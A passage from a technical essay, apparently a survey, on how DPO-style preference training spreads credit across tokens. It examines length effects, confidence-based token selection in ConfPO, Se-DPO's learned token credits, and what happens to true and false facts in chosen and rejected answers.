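After four updates on all tokens, the margin is about 3, and the model gives the right verdict a probability of 95%. The factual tokens contribute only 0.75 of that margin. Four updates on the factual tokens alone would have raised their contribution to 1.41, and their next update would be four times as large as it is when training on all tokens.

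Whether a factual part of 0.75 leaves the fact unlearned depends on β. In the Curie pair, the factual part is β times the change in the log odds of "Warsaw" over "Paris". If the two cities start equally likely, 0.75 means odds of about 2 to 1 when β is 1, but about 1,900 to 1 when β is 0.1, and at those odds the model has plainly learned the fact. To hold the odds at 2 to 1 with β at 0.1, the other tokens would have to contribute about forty times as much as the city. Function words can't contribute that much by becoming more likely in a chosen answer of ordinary length. Sixty words that start at a probability of 0.90 can add at most 0.63 to the margin, which lowers the factor only from 0.50 to 0.35. A much larger margin needs longer answers, less predictable wording or falling probabilities in the rejected answer.

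Margins get that large in practice. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured margins before multiplication by β and found that DPO's reached 160 on short programming tasks, 257 on school maths problems and 465 on competition maths. With β at 0.1, the smallest of these becomes 16, which makes the factor about one ten-millionth. The measurements cover whole answers, so they don't show which tokens supplied the margin.

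They also solved for how the margin of a single pair grows over time. Their solution implies that the time needed to go from 0 to $m$ is proportional to $e^m + m - 1$, so reaching a margin of 6 takes about eighteen times as long as reaching 3. If every token's share of the margin stays fixed, the factual tokens' contribution also doubles between those two points.

In real training, pairs affect one another because they all update the same weights. Xu and colleagues show that once a pair has a large margin, most further change in it comes from other pairs that are still hard for the model. A stalled fact can therefore improve if other pairs also train it. This is more likely to happen with a habit of style, which recurs throughout the data, than with one person's birthplace. Adam, the optimiser Xu and colleagues used, also affects the result because it divides each update by a running average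 of recent gradient sizes. If the factors of all pairs shrink together, Adam largely compensates, but it does not compensate when one pair's margin is much larger than the others'.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses the term "gradient starvation" for a similar problem in training on example answers. In that setting, unlike in DPO, an easy token doesn't directly reduce the factor on a hard one, because each token has its own term in the loss.

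Changing the loss affects when a pair gets strong updates more than how those updates are shared among its tokens. SimPO scales each pair's update by $\sigma(\gamma - m)$, where $m$ is the gap between the pair's two scores. This factor is above one half when the scores are equal and falls to one half when the gap reaches the target $\gamma$. Factual tokens therefore get strong updates for longer, but so does every other token in the pair. IPO, which trains towards a fixed margin, stops updating a pair once it reaches that margin, whichever tokens were responsible.

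Mislabelled pairs can also stop DPO early. When Xu and colleagues flipped a tenth of the labels, the final margin fell from 1,041 to 97. In their theory, the margin settles where the gradients from the correct and flipped labels cancel. For a single pair, they then cancel on the factual tokens too, even if the model has learned little about those tokens.

### A correct ranking can leave the answer unchanged

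Researchers often track preference training by reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. Suppose each of the Curie answers continues for a paragraph, and the wording of that paragraph raises the chosen answer's reward by 1 relative to the other's, while the city adds nothing. The pair counts as correct, but the model has to choose the city before it writes the paragraph, and it still chooses "Paris" as often as before training.

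Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *TAB-PO* for models that extract structured records from text. Their chosen and rejected records share nearly all their brackets and field names and differ in a few labels that determine whether the record is right. They call the spread of the update over the shared tokens "gradient dilution" and argue that the margin can grow even while some correct labels become less likely. Text before the first difference cancels exactly, as in the Curie pair, so only shared tokens after that point can cause the dilution.

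*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well a policy ranks answers and how well it writes them. The policy was trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons. As it moved away from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate of its own answers against the reference model's rose to a peak and then fell. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows formally that this can happen, with examples in which the model with the lower DPO loss also has the lower win rate. *Ultra-DPO* attributes the decline to a mismatch between the fixed training answers and the new ones the policy had begun to write. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can keep getting better at ranking answers while its own answers get worse, but it doesn't show that any particular kind of word is responsible.

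### Why longer answers have more total weight

DPO adds up token rewards, so an answer's total weight equals its number of tokens. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected answer has 50, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The chosen answer's log-probability rises by 10 and the rejected answer's by 2.5. At β = 0.1, the margin grows by 0.75 and the shared factor drops from 0.50 to 0.32. The gain from 50 of the chosen answer's tokens is cancelled by the gain in the rejected answer, and the other 150 tokens widen the margin regardless of their content.

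Training also has a reason to move in whichever direction helps. Suppose every token's gradient contains a common part $g$, which might correspond to a general increase in the model's confidence. Chosen tokens add $g$ to the gradient of the margin and rejected tokens subtract it, which leaves $\beta(L_w - L_l)g$, where $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths of the two answers. A small update with learning rate η then changes the margin through this common part by

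$$\Delta m = \eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,(L_w - L_l)^2\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

The square makes the change positive whichever answer is longer. The update raises the probability of tokens in general when the chosen answer is longer and lowers it when the rejected answer is longer. Over a whole dataset, these increases and decreases largely cancel unless either the chosen or the rejected answers tend to be longer.

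Published results conflict on whether a longer chosen answer weakens or strengthens the update. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that DPO can overestimate or underestimate rewards because of length, and proposes comparing equal numbers of sampled tokens from the two answers. Overestimating the reward of a longer chosen answer would inflate the pair's margin and weaken its update. But *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plotted the DPO loss of 1,000 random pairs and found larger losses, and therefore smaller margins and stronger updates, when the chosen answer was longer.

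Both can be right, because the sign of length's effect depends on whether token rewards have risen or fallen. DPO often lowers the implicit rewards of both answers. If every token in the example lost 0.05 instead of gaining it, the longer chosen answer would lose more, the margin would be −0.75 and the factor would rise to 0.68. The factual tokens in that pair would get a stronger update than at the start, so length distorts the factor but does not always weaken the update to factual tokens.

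*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found little or no correlation between DPO's implicit reward and length on answers from the training distribution. On new answers from the trained policy, however, length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward. The length argument therefore seems to apply mainly to answers that differ from the training data.

Reducing the influence of length changes what models write. The method in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) produced answers 10–40% shorter than DPO's. A simpler remedy is to average the token rewards, as SimPO averages log-probabilities. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a version of DPO that does this, with β set to 5. Each answer then has the same total weight, so filler no longer adds weight to a long answer, but it does reduce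 the weight of any fact in that answer, as in SimPO.

### Training on confident tokens alone

ConfPO, by Yoon and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether predictable tokens can produce a good ranking and nothing else. It is also the study that found the negative correlation between a token's confidence and its gradient. When the researchers split the tokens of each answer at its average probability, the less confident group had larger gradients throughout training, in both chosen and rejected answers. Measuring a token's gradient needs a separate backward pass, while its probability is already available during training, so they used confidence as a substitute.

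To explain the correlation, they wrote the gradient norm of a token's log-probability as a ratio:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta \rVert}{\pi_\theta}$$

They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its causes, to estimate how much of the variation comes from each half of the ratio. They chose a version of the method that allows for related inputs, because the numerator also depends on the token's probability. In both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the denominator accounted for more of the variation. The analysis supports the link between confidence and gradient size, which the $2(1-p)$ result already predicts at the logits. It doesn't show whether a large gradient moves the model towards anything a rater cares about.

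In their next experiment, they trained with SimPO in three separate runs, using all tokens, only the high-confidence tokens, or only the low-confidence tokens. Each run computed the reward from only the tokens it used. All three reached high reward accuracy. They then compared the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a version of GPT-4 judges answers to 805 questions. The model trained on high-confidence tokens gained almost nothing over its starting point or got worse. The model trained on low-confidence tokens beat the one trained on all tokens.

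So the confident tokens contained enough information to separate chosen answers from rejected ones, but learning to separate them that way didn't improve the model's own answers. Memorising the training pairs is an unlikely explanation, because Yoon and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, and the model would normally have scored each pair before learning from it. Differences in style seem more likely, since a consistent difference in phrasing could show up across many predictable words.

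It is less clear that confident tokens hold back the others in ordinary training. The high-confidence run left uncertain tokens out of the loss altogether, so the shared factor could not have weakened their gradients. The comparison between the low-confidence run and the run on all tokens is more relevant. Yoon and colleagues suggest that confident tokens can overshadow more informative ones, and the shared factor is one way that could happen. But dropping the confident tokens removes both their gradients and their effect on the factor. A run that dropped those gradients but still computed the factor from every token would separate the two effects.

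A plain-language summary by Yoon and colleagues gives "the" and "a" as examples of simple fillers, but the experiment didn't sort tokens by word class. Its high-confidence group would include many function words, but also the later pieces of names and any fact the model had already learned. AlpacaEval 2 records which answer a judge prefers and doesn't count factual errors, so a clearer or fuller answer may win even if it contains the same wrong date as the other.

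### ConfPO's rule and its results

ConfPO turns the low-confidence run into a method. For each answer, it computes the average probability of the tokens under the current policy and keeps those at or below the average:

$$s(y_t) = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

The SimPO version then averages the log-probabilities of the kept tokens. The selection changes as the policy trains. The share of tokens kept rose from about 40% at the start of training to 45% in Mistral 7B and 49% in Llama 3 8B by the end. The kept tokens were spread almost evenly throughout an answer.

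On a question about sorting five numbers, ConfPO's rule selected the wrong final answer, "1", in the rejected response. With "22", which is two tokens, it can keep the first digit and drop the second, because the second is easy to predict from the first. The rule works well when the model is unsure of a fact, but badly when the model is confidently wrong. If the policy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 in the rejected Curie answer, and the average token probability in that answer is 0.7, ConfPO drops "Paris" and applies no direct pressure against it. "Warsaw", which has a low probability in the chosen answer, would still get an update.

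Yoon and colleagues compared ConfPO with SimPO on four starting models. The Base models had been fine-tuned only on example conversations, while the Instruct models were their developers' finished assistants. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 problem-solving queries. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: SimPO → ConfPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw: SimPO → ConfPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO → ConfPO |
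| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Base | 27.1 → 28.9 | 23.4 → 26.7 | 13.8 → 16.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.0 → 39.1 | 37.3 → 38.4 | 21.0 → 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 27.0 → 28.3 | 25.7 → 32.7 | 21.1 → 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48.8 → 49.1 | 44.4 → 45.0 | 32.6 → 32.8 |

ConfPO scored higher than SimPO in every comparison, but most of the gains are small. The raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates have standard deviations of about 1.6 points. The one large gain was seven points for Llama 3 Base, where ConfPO's answers were 50% longer than SimPO's, and it shrinks to 1.3 points after the correction for length. On the other three models, the two methods produced answers of similar length. The Arena-Hard confidence intervals can't be used to judge the gains, because the ones reported for ConfPO are identical for all four models and don't contain ConfPO's score for three of them.

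Tuning may also explain part of the difference. ConfPO generally worked best with a higher target margin γ than SimPO uses, and a higher γ keeps the shared factor large for longer. However, Yoon and colleagues compared many settings on the two Base models, plotting win rate against distance from the reference model, and ConfPO's curve lay above SimPO's.

To test whether training on fewer tokens was enough by itself, a control run used the same share of tokens chosen at random. The length-controlled win rate fell to 23.3 on Mistral Base and 24.0 on Llama 3 Base, below SimPO on both. This fits a proof in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that, for a length-averaged form of DPO, scoring a random subset of positions leaves the average reward and its gradient the same in expectation. Random selection therefore mainly adds noise, and ConfPO's advantage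 has to come from which tokens it keeps. The exact cut-off mattered less. A fixed threshold of 0.6 and a geometric average also beat SimPO, though on Mistral Base the geometric average led by only 0.1 points in length-controlled win rate.

The gains were larger when Yoon and colleagues applied the same rule to DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.1 to 23.3 on Mistral Base and from 25.4 to 29.4 on Llama 3 Base, and the raw rate rose by about four points on each. They retrained SimPO for their comparison, but the baseline DPO scores came from models released by Meng and colleagues, so differences in training could account for some of the gap. ConfPO also changes the scale of DPO's reward, which is a sum over tokens, by removing more than half the terms. At the same β, the margin may grow more slowly and the shared factor may stay higher for longer, even if the tokens ConfPO keeps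 are no more informative than the ones it drops.

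## Which tokens receive the reward in trained models

ConfPO's experiments compared the outputs of models trained on different groups of tokens, so they don't show which tokens receive the reward when DPO trains on every token. Measuring that requires running a trained policy and its reference model over the same answer and computing the implicit reward of each token. This takes little compute, but most published results are pictures of a few answers, with the tokens coloured by reward.

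### Line breaks in worked solutions

Zhao and colleagues write that the implicit reward can give disproportionate importance to punctuation and line breaks. They cite *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, by Hongzhan Chen and colleagues, which proposes a rival reward model called Q-RM. The paper's text mentions line breaks but not punctuation. Its evidence is ten pictures of solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. In one, DPO gives large rewards to the line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution, but not to amounts such as 7 and 133 dollars.

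Chen and colleagues standardised the rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before plotting them, which can make an unchanged token look rewarded. DPO tends to lower token probabilities overall, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* reports for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. If the average reward in an answer is −0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.02, a line break whose probability hasn't changed has a raw reward of 0 but is plotted at +1.5. This is most likely to happen with predictable tokens, because their probabilities usually change least. The plots therefore don't show whether training made a line break more likely or left its probability unchanged.

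The training data may also have led DPO to reward line breaks. Nine models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote 108 solutions to each problem, and Chen and colleagues paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The stronger models probably supplied more of the correct solutions, and models differ in how they lay out their working, so layout could help predict which solution is right. Pairing only solutions by the same model would make layout a much weaker clue.

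If line breaks receive similar rewards in both solutions, most of that reward cancels in DPO's margin. Their rewards matter more when developers use the token rewards directly, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the model's first answer was right 68.7% of the time with DPO's token rewards, 66.3% with a reward model that scores only whole solutions, and 72.2% with Q-RM. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the figures were 27.4%, 27.2% and 33.0%. DPO's token rewards therefore helped somewhat on the dataset in the pictures, though less than Q-RM's. The two reward models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to line breaks. Q-RM was worse than DPO at ranking whole answers in all four categories of RewardBench, a test for reward models, which again shows that ranking answers well and assigning credit well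 are different skills.

### No count by word class

Ten pictures from a paper promoting a rival method are weak evidence about how much reward function words receive. No published study appears to measure DPO's implicit reward by part of speech, so the share that goes to conjunctions or prepositions is unknown.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* already averages the change in log-probability for each token in the vocabulary, using held-out answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with answers scored by GPT-4. Sorting these averages into word classes and weighting each by how often its token occurs would supply most of the missing data on how reward is divided among word classes.

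*Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that simple rules can sort every token in the vocabulary into one of eight categories. Articles, prepositions, pronouns, auxiliaries and the word "and" count as function words, while "because" and "however" count as reasoning connectives. The paper applies these categories to token weights in reinforcement learning, not to DPO's implicit rewards. The rules are also based only on the token itself, so the "to" in "to Paris" and the "to" in "to write" fall into the same category.

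A count of the tokens that receive the most reward needs to be compared with how often those tokens occur. When Saini and colleagues split the answers in HH-RLHF into tokens for a Qwen model, 69 token types made up 55.1% of the text. Those types would therefore receive about 55% of the reward even if every token were rewarded equally. Their lists of frequent tokens also mix function words with other tokens. One list of 50 includes "the", "and", "of" and "in", but also commas, asterisks and line breaks.

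Saini and colleagues tested whether frequent tokens are enough to predict which answer people prefer. They cut answers down to their frequent tokens and used PairRM, an existing model for ranking answers, to compare the fragments. Its rankings matched those of human raters 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 67.8% for complete answers. Agreement was 61.4% when they removed only the frequent tokens, and 56.7% when they removed the same number of tokens at random.

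Frequent tokens alone therefore carry little information about quality. But the fragments have no context, while DPO's reward for "of" depends on the text before it. A policy could still gain reward from function words in phrases typical of chosen answers.

### Rewards over a training run

Zhao and colleagues report statistics rather than pictures, but they didn't sort tokens by word class either. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples, in a single pass, and saved 15 evenly spaced checkpoints. At each checkpoint they computed the implicit rewards on 200 samples and ranked the tokens by absolute reward. The top fifth of tokens early in training and the top fifth at the end overlapped by 56%.

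The early ranking is unreliable, but it predicts the final one far better than chance. A token in the early top fifth had a 56% chance of being in the final top fifth, while a token outside it had an 11% chance. The paper presents the 56% overlap as small, but two unrelated selections of a fifth of the tokens would share only 20%.

The ranking also became more similar to the final one during training, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as gradual stabilisation. However, the correlation must reach 1 at the end, when the final ranking is compared with itself. Even a random walk would show a steady rise, because its correlation with its end point is $\sqrt{f}$ after a fraction $f$ of its steps. The rise therefore doesn't show that the rewards settled on the right tokens.

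To choose the credits $c_t$ that multiply the token rewards in Se-DPO, Zhao and colleagues treat each measured reward as a true reward $r_t^*$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. They then ask which non-negative credits minimise the noise in the total for a fixed amount of signal:

$$\min_c \sum_t c_t^2\sigma_t^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t c_t|r_t^*| = C$$

Setting the derivative $2c_t\sigma_t^2 - \lambda|r_t^*|$ to zero, where λ is the multiplier for the constraint, gives

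$$c_t^* \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

A token should get more credit if its reward is large and less if its reward is noisy. The proof assumes that the noise at different positions is uncorrelated, which seems a fair approximation because the correlation between adjacent tokens was below 0.05 in the paper's data. The assumption that $r_t^*$ is worth amplifying is harder to justify, because the proposition describes how to preserve the reward that DPO has assigned, whether or not that reward went to the tokens a rater cared about.

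Neither $r_t^*$ nor $\sigma_t^2$ can be observed directly, so Zhao and colleagues use the measured reward in place of $r_t^*$ and the reference model's entropy in place of $\sigma_t^2$. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They justify using it by citing a rank correlation of 0.86 between the entropy at a position and the variance of that position's implicit reward over the second half of the checkpoints.

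This correlation is the best statistic available on how rewards behave at predictable positions, where many function words occur. Rewards there stayed relatively steady late in training. This is expected from the gradient, since an update usually changes the log-probability of an uncertain token more than that of a confident one. The variance therefore includes what the model was still learning about uncertain tokens as well as noise.

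Applied literally, the formula could give too much credit to the wrong tokens. Suppose a name has a reward of 0.10 at a position with entropy 2.0, and a line break has a reward of 0.02 at a position with entropy 0.1. Dividing reward by entropy gives 0.05 for the name and 0.20 for the line break, so the line break would get four times the credit of the name with a fifth of its reward. Zhao and colleagues recognised that the ratio can give huge credits to tokens with negligible rewards, and replaced it with a small neural network.

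For the first 4% of training steps, Se-DPO is ordinary DPO. After that, a network assigns each token a credit based on the size of its reward and the reference entropy at its position. Se-DPO divides these credits by their mean, so they average 1 in each answer. The network trains on the same preference loss as the policy, so it learns to favour the kinds of token that widen the margin. That loss doesn't distinguish names from commas. In a separate run, the learned credits changed more than the rewards had, and the top fifth of tokens by credit early in training had a 33.6% overlap with the final top fifth. The method lengthened one training run from 97 minutes to 104.

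### Se-DPO's scores

For the main experiments, each model generated five answers per prompt, and a reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) picked the best and the worst. This produced about 60,000 pairs for each setting. The table compares DPO with Se-DPO. MT-Bench consists of two-turn questions with answers graded out of 10, and its win rate comes from comparisons with GPT-4's answers.

| Model and ranker | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench grade | MT-Bench win rate |
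| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 47.2 | 30.4 → 42.6 | 8.0 → 7.4 | 37.5 → 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 50.6 | 36.2 → 43.3 | 8.2 → 6.9 | 46.3 → 40.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 34.2 | 23.2 → 28.8 | 7.9 → 8.3 | 29.4 → 42.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 44.4 | 26.4 → 29.6 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 43.1 → 42.3 |

Se-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in every setting. With Llama 3 8B and ArmoRM, its answers were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but it still led by 9.2 points after the correction for length. TGDPO, which takes its token weights from a separately trained model, beat Se-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the 3B Llama and on Arena-Hard with Gemma.

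The MT-Bench grades for Llama 3 8B are a serious exception. The released model had a grade of 7.9, and Se-DPO lowered it with both rankers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that average grades and win rates can diverge, which fits the PairRM setting, but with ArmoRM the win rate fell too.

The category scores for PairRM suggest where Se-DPO did worse than DPO. Se-DPO scored between 9.4 and 9.6 on writing, roleplay, science and humanities, but 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on maths. The paper gives no such breakdown for DPO, but Se-DPO's scores in the first four categories were so close to the maximum of 10 that they can explain less than half of the gap between DPO's overall 8.0 and Se-DPO's 7.4. Most of the gap must come from reasoning, coding, maths and extracting information from text, where answers are more often plainly right or wrong. Concentrating credit on the tokens with strong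 implicit rewards thus improved the answers that judges liked, but apparently did harm where correctness is easiest to check.

### Does misplaced credit fade with training?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the noisy credit in Chen and colleagues' paper reflects an early stage of training, not an inherent limitation of the implicit reward. They are right at the optimum, where a line break that doesn't change how good the answer is likely to be has an implicit reward of zero. Their argument holds in practice only if training gets close enough to that optimum.

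The paper Zhao and colleagues cite doesn't fit the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained their reward models for one full pass through the data. For GSM8K they had 45,364 pairs, more than twenty times as many examples as in Zhao and colleagues' diagnostic run, which was also a single pass. If the last checkpoint of that run counts as late training, so do the models in the pictures.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments provide better support. In one comparison, they computed credits once, after the first 4% of training, and then froze them. The frozen credits beat DPO by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, a much smaller gain than from credits that were updated throughout training. Credits from very early in training therefore seem to be poor. But the experiment doesn't show that later credits are accurate, because credits that track the current policy could help for other reasons. One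 could test this by using fixed credits from a finished DPO model throughout a new run.

Their tests of how long to run ordinary DPO before using the token rewards are harder to explain. If early rewards are mostly noise, waiting longer should help, although it also leaves less time for the credits to affect training. On the 3B Llama, Arena-Hard scores were 22.1 with no waiting period, 28.8 with a wait of 4% of training, 22.8 at 20% and 25.2 at 50%. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was highest with no waiting period. This irregular pattern is probably partly due to chance.

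Zhao and colleagues never measured how much reward went to punctuation or line breaks at any checkpoint, although their claim is about those tokens and they already had the data to test it. In a few examples they looked at, variable names received more of the learned credit than comment markers in code, and character names were favoured in fiction, but line breaks could still get high credit in poems. That seems reasonable because a line break is part of a poem's content, and it shows that a rule against rewarding line breaks would sometimes be wrong.

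The early-training explanation remains unproven, and the evidence leans against it as a full explanation. More than half of the tokens with the strongest early rewards were still in the top fifth at the end of training. Pairs with large margins also stop producing strong updates, so there is less chance to correct credit that went to the wrong tokens at the start.

### The almost uniform picture

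Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a different pattern in the number-sorting example. DPO's rewards there were nearly uniform across tokens, rather than concentrated on line breaks, so the problem is that DPO barely distinguishes between tokens.

The disagreement with Chen and colleagues may partly come from how the rewards are presented. Standardising gives every set of rewards the same spread, so nearly equal rewards can look sharply uneven, whereas Jiang and colleagues describe their values as plain implicit rewards. The two papers also used different models and different kinds of question. The published pictures, including those from Rafailov and colleagues' test with planted errors, show one case of good credit assignment, one of nearly uniform credit, and several of credit on line breaks,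 but a dozen or so examples can't show which pattern is typical.

Jiang and colleagues report statistics for whole answers. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, DPO gave the chosen answer the higher reward 72.2% of the time, with an average margin of 0.54. Their method, which puts more weight on the tokens that differ between the two answers, raised these figures to 73.6% and 0.74. In the example, it gave higher rewards to important tokens such as "descending order". If the example is representative, visibly better credit assignment raised ranking accuracy by only 1.4 points, so ranking accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model assigns credit.

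### Early tokens

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured DPO's effects by position in the answer. It compared a Llama 3 8B model after DPO with its reference model on 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca and UltraFeedback datasets. For each position, it estimated the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. The divergence was high at the start of answers and fell as they went on.

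KL divergence has a direct connection to implicit reward. At a given prefix,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_t\big]$$

so the measurement is, up to the factor β, the average implicit reward of the tokens the policy itself would choose. On the policy's own text, then, reward is concentrated in the opening. This average can't be negative, so it doesn't capture the falls in probability that widen the margin in rejected answers. The policy had also been through iterative DPO, which repeats training with new pairs, and a single round on a fixed dataset might give a different curve.

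The opening matters because it commits the model to a kind of answer. Once the policy has begun with a refusal, a numbered list or a particular claim, the reference model will often predict much the same later tokens, even if the two models would rarely have chosen the same opening.

Qi and colleagues also truncated the training answers and ran DPO on what was left, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.9 with complete answers, 25.2 with the first half and 24.9 with the first 40%. With only the first quarter, it dropped to 21.1, slightly below the starting model's 21.5. So the useful signal extends well beyond the first few words, though the second half of each answer added no measurable benefit.

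The same was true of separate reward models that Qi and colleagues trained to predict UltraFeedback's truthfulness ratings. Accuracy was 85% with complete answers, 81% with the first fifth and 64% with the first tenth. Some answers state their main claim at once, but it seems unlikely that most false statements occur in the first fifth of an answer, so these models probably also relied on signs of general quality.

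### Position or word class?

If early tokens get larger rewards, a word class could appear to receive more reward simply because it is common at the start of answers. The table shows an invented 100-token answer in which the size of a token's reward depends only on its position. The remaining tokens belong to neither class.

| | Function words | Factual tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 20 tokens, reward 0.05 each | 12 | 1 |
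| Other 80 tokens, reward 0.01 each | 32 | 12 |
| Average reward per token | 0.021 | 0.013 |

Function words average 60% more reward than factual tokens, but this gap comes from their positions in the answer, since a function word and a fact at the same position always get the same amount. A researcher who compared only word classes would conclude that grammar was absorbing credit. If the answer opened with "Warsaw", position would make factual tokens look favoured instead.

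Position in the answer explains the line breaks in Chen and colleagues' pictures less convincingly, because line breaks occur throughout a worked solution. Position within a phrase or a step could still matter. Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong passage usually had a low probability under the policy, while later tokens had higher ones. The later tokens were predictable because the mistake had already begun. But predictability alone probably doesn't explain why reward concentrates in the openings of answers, since the low-confidence tokens that ConfPO selected were spread almost evenly through each answer.

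To separate these effects, a study would have to compare function words and factual tokens that have similar positions and similar reference-model probabilities. It would also have to use raw rewards, include both chosen and rejected answers, and repeat the comparison at several points in training. If function words such as "of" still gained more reward than factual tokens such as names, word class would be the most likely explanation.

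## What happens to the tokens that state facts

A reward on a factual token helps only if it has the right sign, and in DPO the sign comes from the label on the whole answer. A longer pair of answers to the prompt "Who was Marie Curie?" shows how that label applies to different facts.

- Chosen: Marie Curie, born in 1867, grew up in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes. She died in 1943.
- Rejected: Marie Curie, born in 1867, grew up in Paris and won two Nobel Prizes. She discovered polonium.

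The rater chose the first answer because it names the right city, and did not notice that it gives the wrong year for Curie's death (she died in 1934). The rejected answer names the wrong city, but its last sentence is true.

### One pair, three cases

| Token | True? | Where it appears | Direct effect of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1867 | yes | both answers, before they diverge | none |
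| two | yes | both answers, after they diverge | up after "Warsaw", down after "Paris" |
| Warsaw | yes | chosen answer only | up |
| Paris | no | rejected answer only | down |
| 1943 | no | chosen answer only | up |
| polonium | yes | rejected answer only | down |

The terms for "1867" cancel exactly, like those for the shared opening in the shorter Curie pair. They would also cancel if both answers gave the wrong year, so training on this pair doesn't teach the model the date or correct it. The date's probability can still drift, because the updates from later tokens change weights that all positions share.

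"Two" gets opposite pushes in two similar contexts. Suppose that only the final weight matrix changes, that the model predicts the same probabilities $p$ in both contexts, and that the vectors $h_w$ and $h_l$ representing those contexts have equal length and cosine similarity $c$. The net update to the matrix is proportional to

$$(e_{\text{two}} - p)(h_w - h_l)^\top$$

where $e_{\text{two}}$ has a 1 in the position for "two" and zeros elsewhere. In the chosen context, a fraction $1-c$ of the original push survives, which is 5% if $c$ is 0.95. In a third context equally similar to both, such as a direct question about how many Nobel Prizes Curie won, the update has no effect. At most, the model learns that "two" goes with answers mentioning Warsaw.

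A token that appears in only one answer is rewarded or penalised according to that answer's label. This gives the right signal for the cities, but it rewards the false "1943" and penalises the true "polonium". The size of the push doesn't depend on whether the token is true. If the policy gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.30 and "1943" a probability of 0.05, their gradient norms at the logits are 1.4 and 1.9, so the false year gets a stronger push than the city that decided the preference. Raising "1943" also lowers the competing tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so if the correct "1934" is the most likely of them, it is lowered the most. Penalising "polonium" may do less harm, because some of its probability could go to "radium", which Curie also discovered.

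Dutulescu and colleagues raise the same problem with correct facts and arithmetic in rejected answers. Other preference pairs can offset this if raters generally prefer answers with more true statements, because "polonium" would then appear more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. This is less likely to help with a date that occurs in only one pair.

Developers can also choose pairs that put fewer facts at risk. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a model that writes chest X-ray reports to stop referring to earlier scans it had never seen. Their rejected reports contained such references, and GPT-4 removed them to make the chosen reports. Banerjee and colleagues warn that standard DPO would harshly penalise every token in a rejected report, including correct findings.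 This overstates the problem for their data, because most of those findings also appear in the chosen report, so much of the penalty cancels. GPT-4 missed about 40% of the references, but those stayed in both reports, so DPO did little to encourage them. Their DPO runs, some with equal token weights and some with less weight on unrelated lines, made references to earlier scans 3.2 to 4.8 times rarer while maintaining clinical accuracy.

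Creating a preference pair by editing one answer protects the facts left unchanged, because they appear in both answers. It also makes the two answers very similar, which creates a different risk.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Even a true, correctly labelled token such as "Warsaw" can lose probability. DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and this gap can grow while both answers become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the loss falls. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

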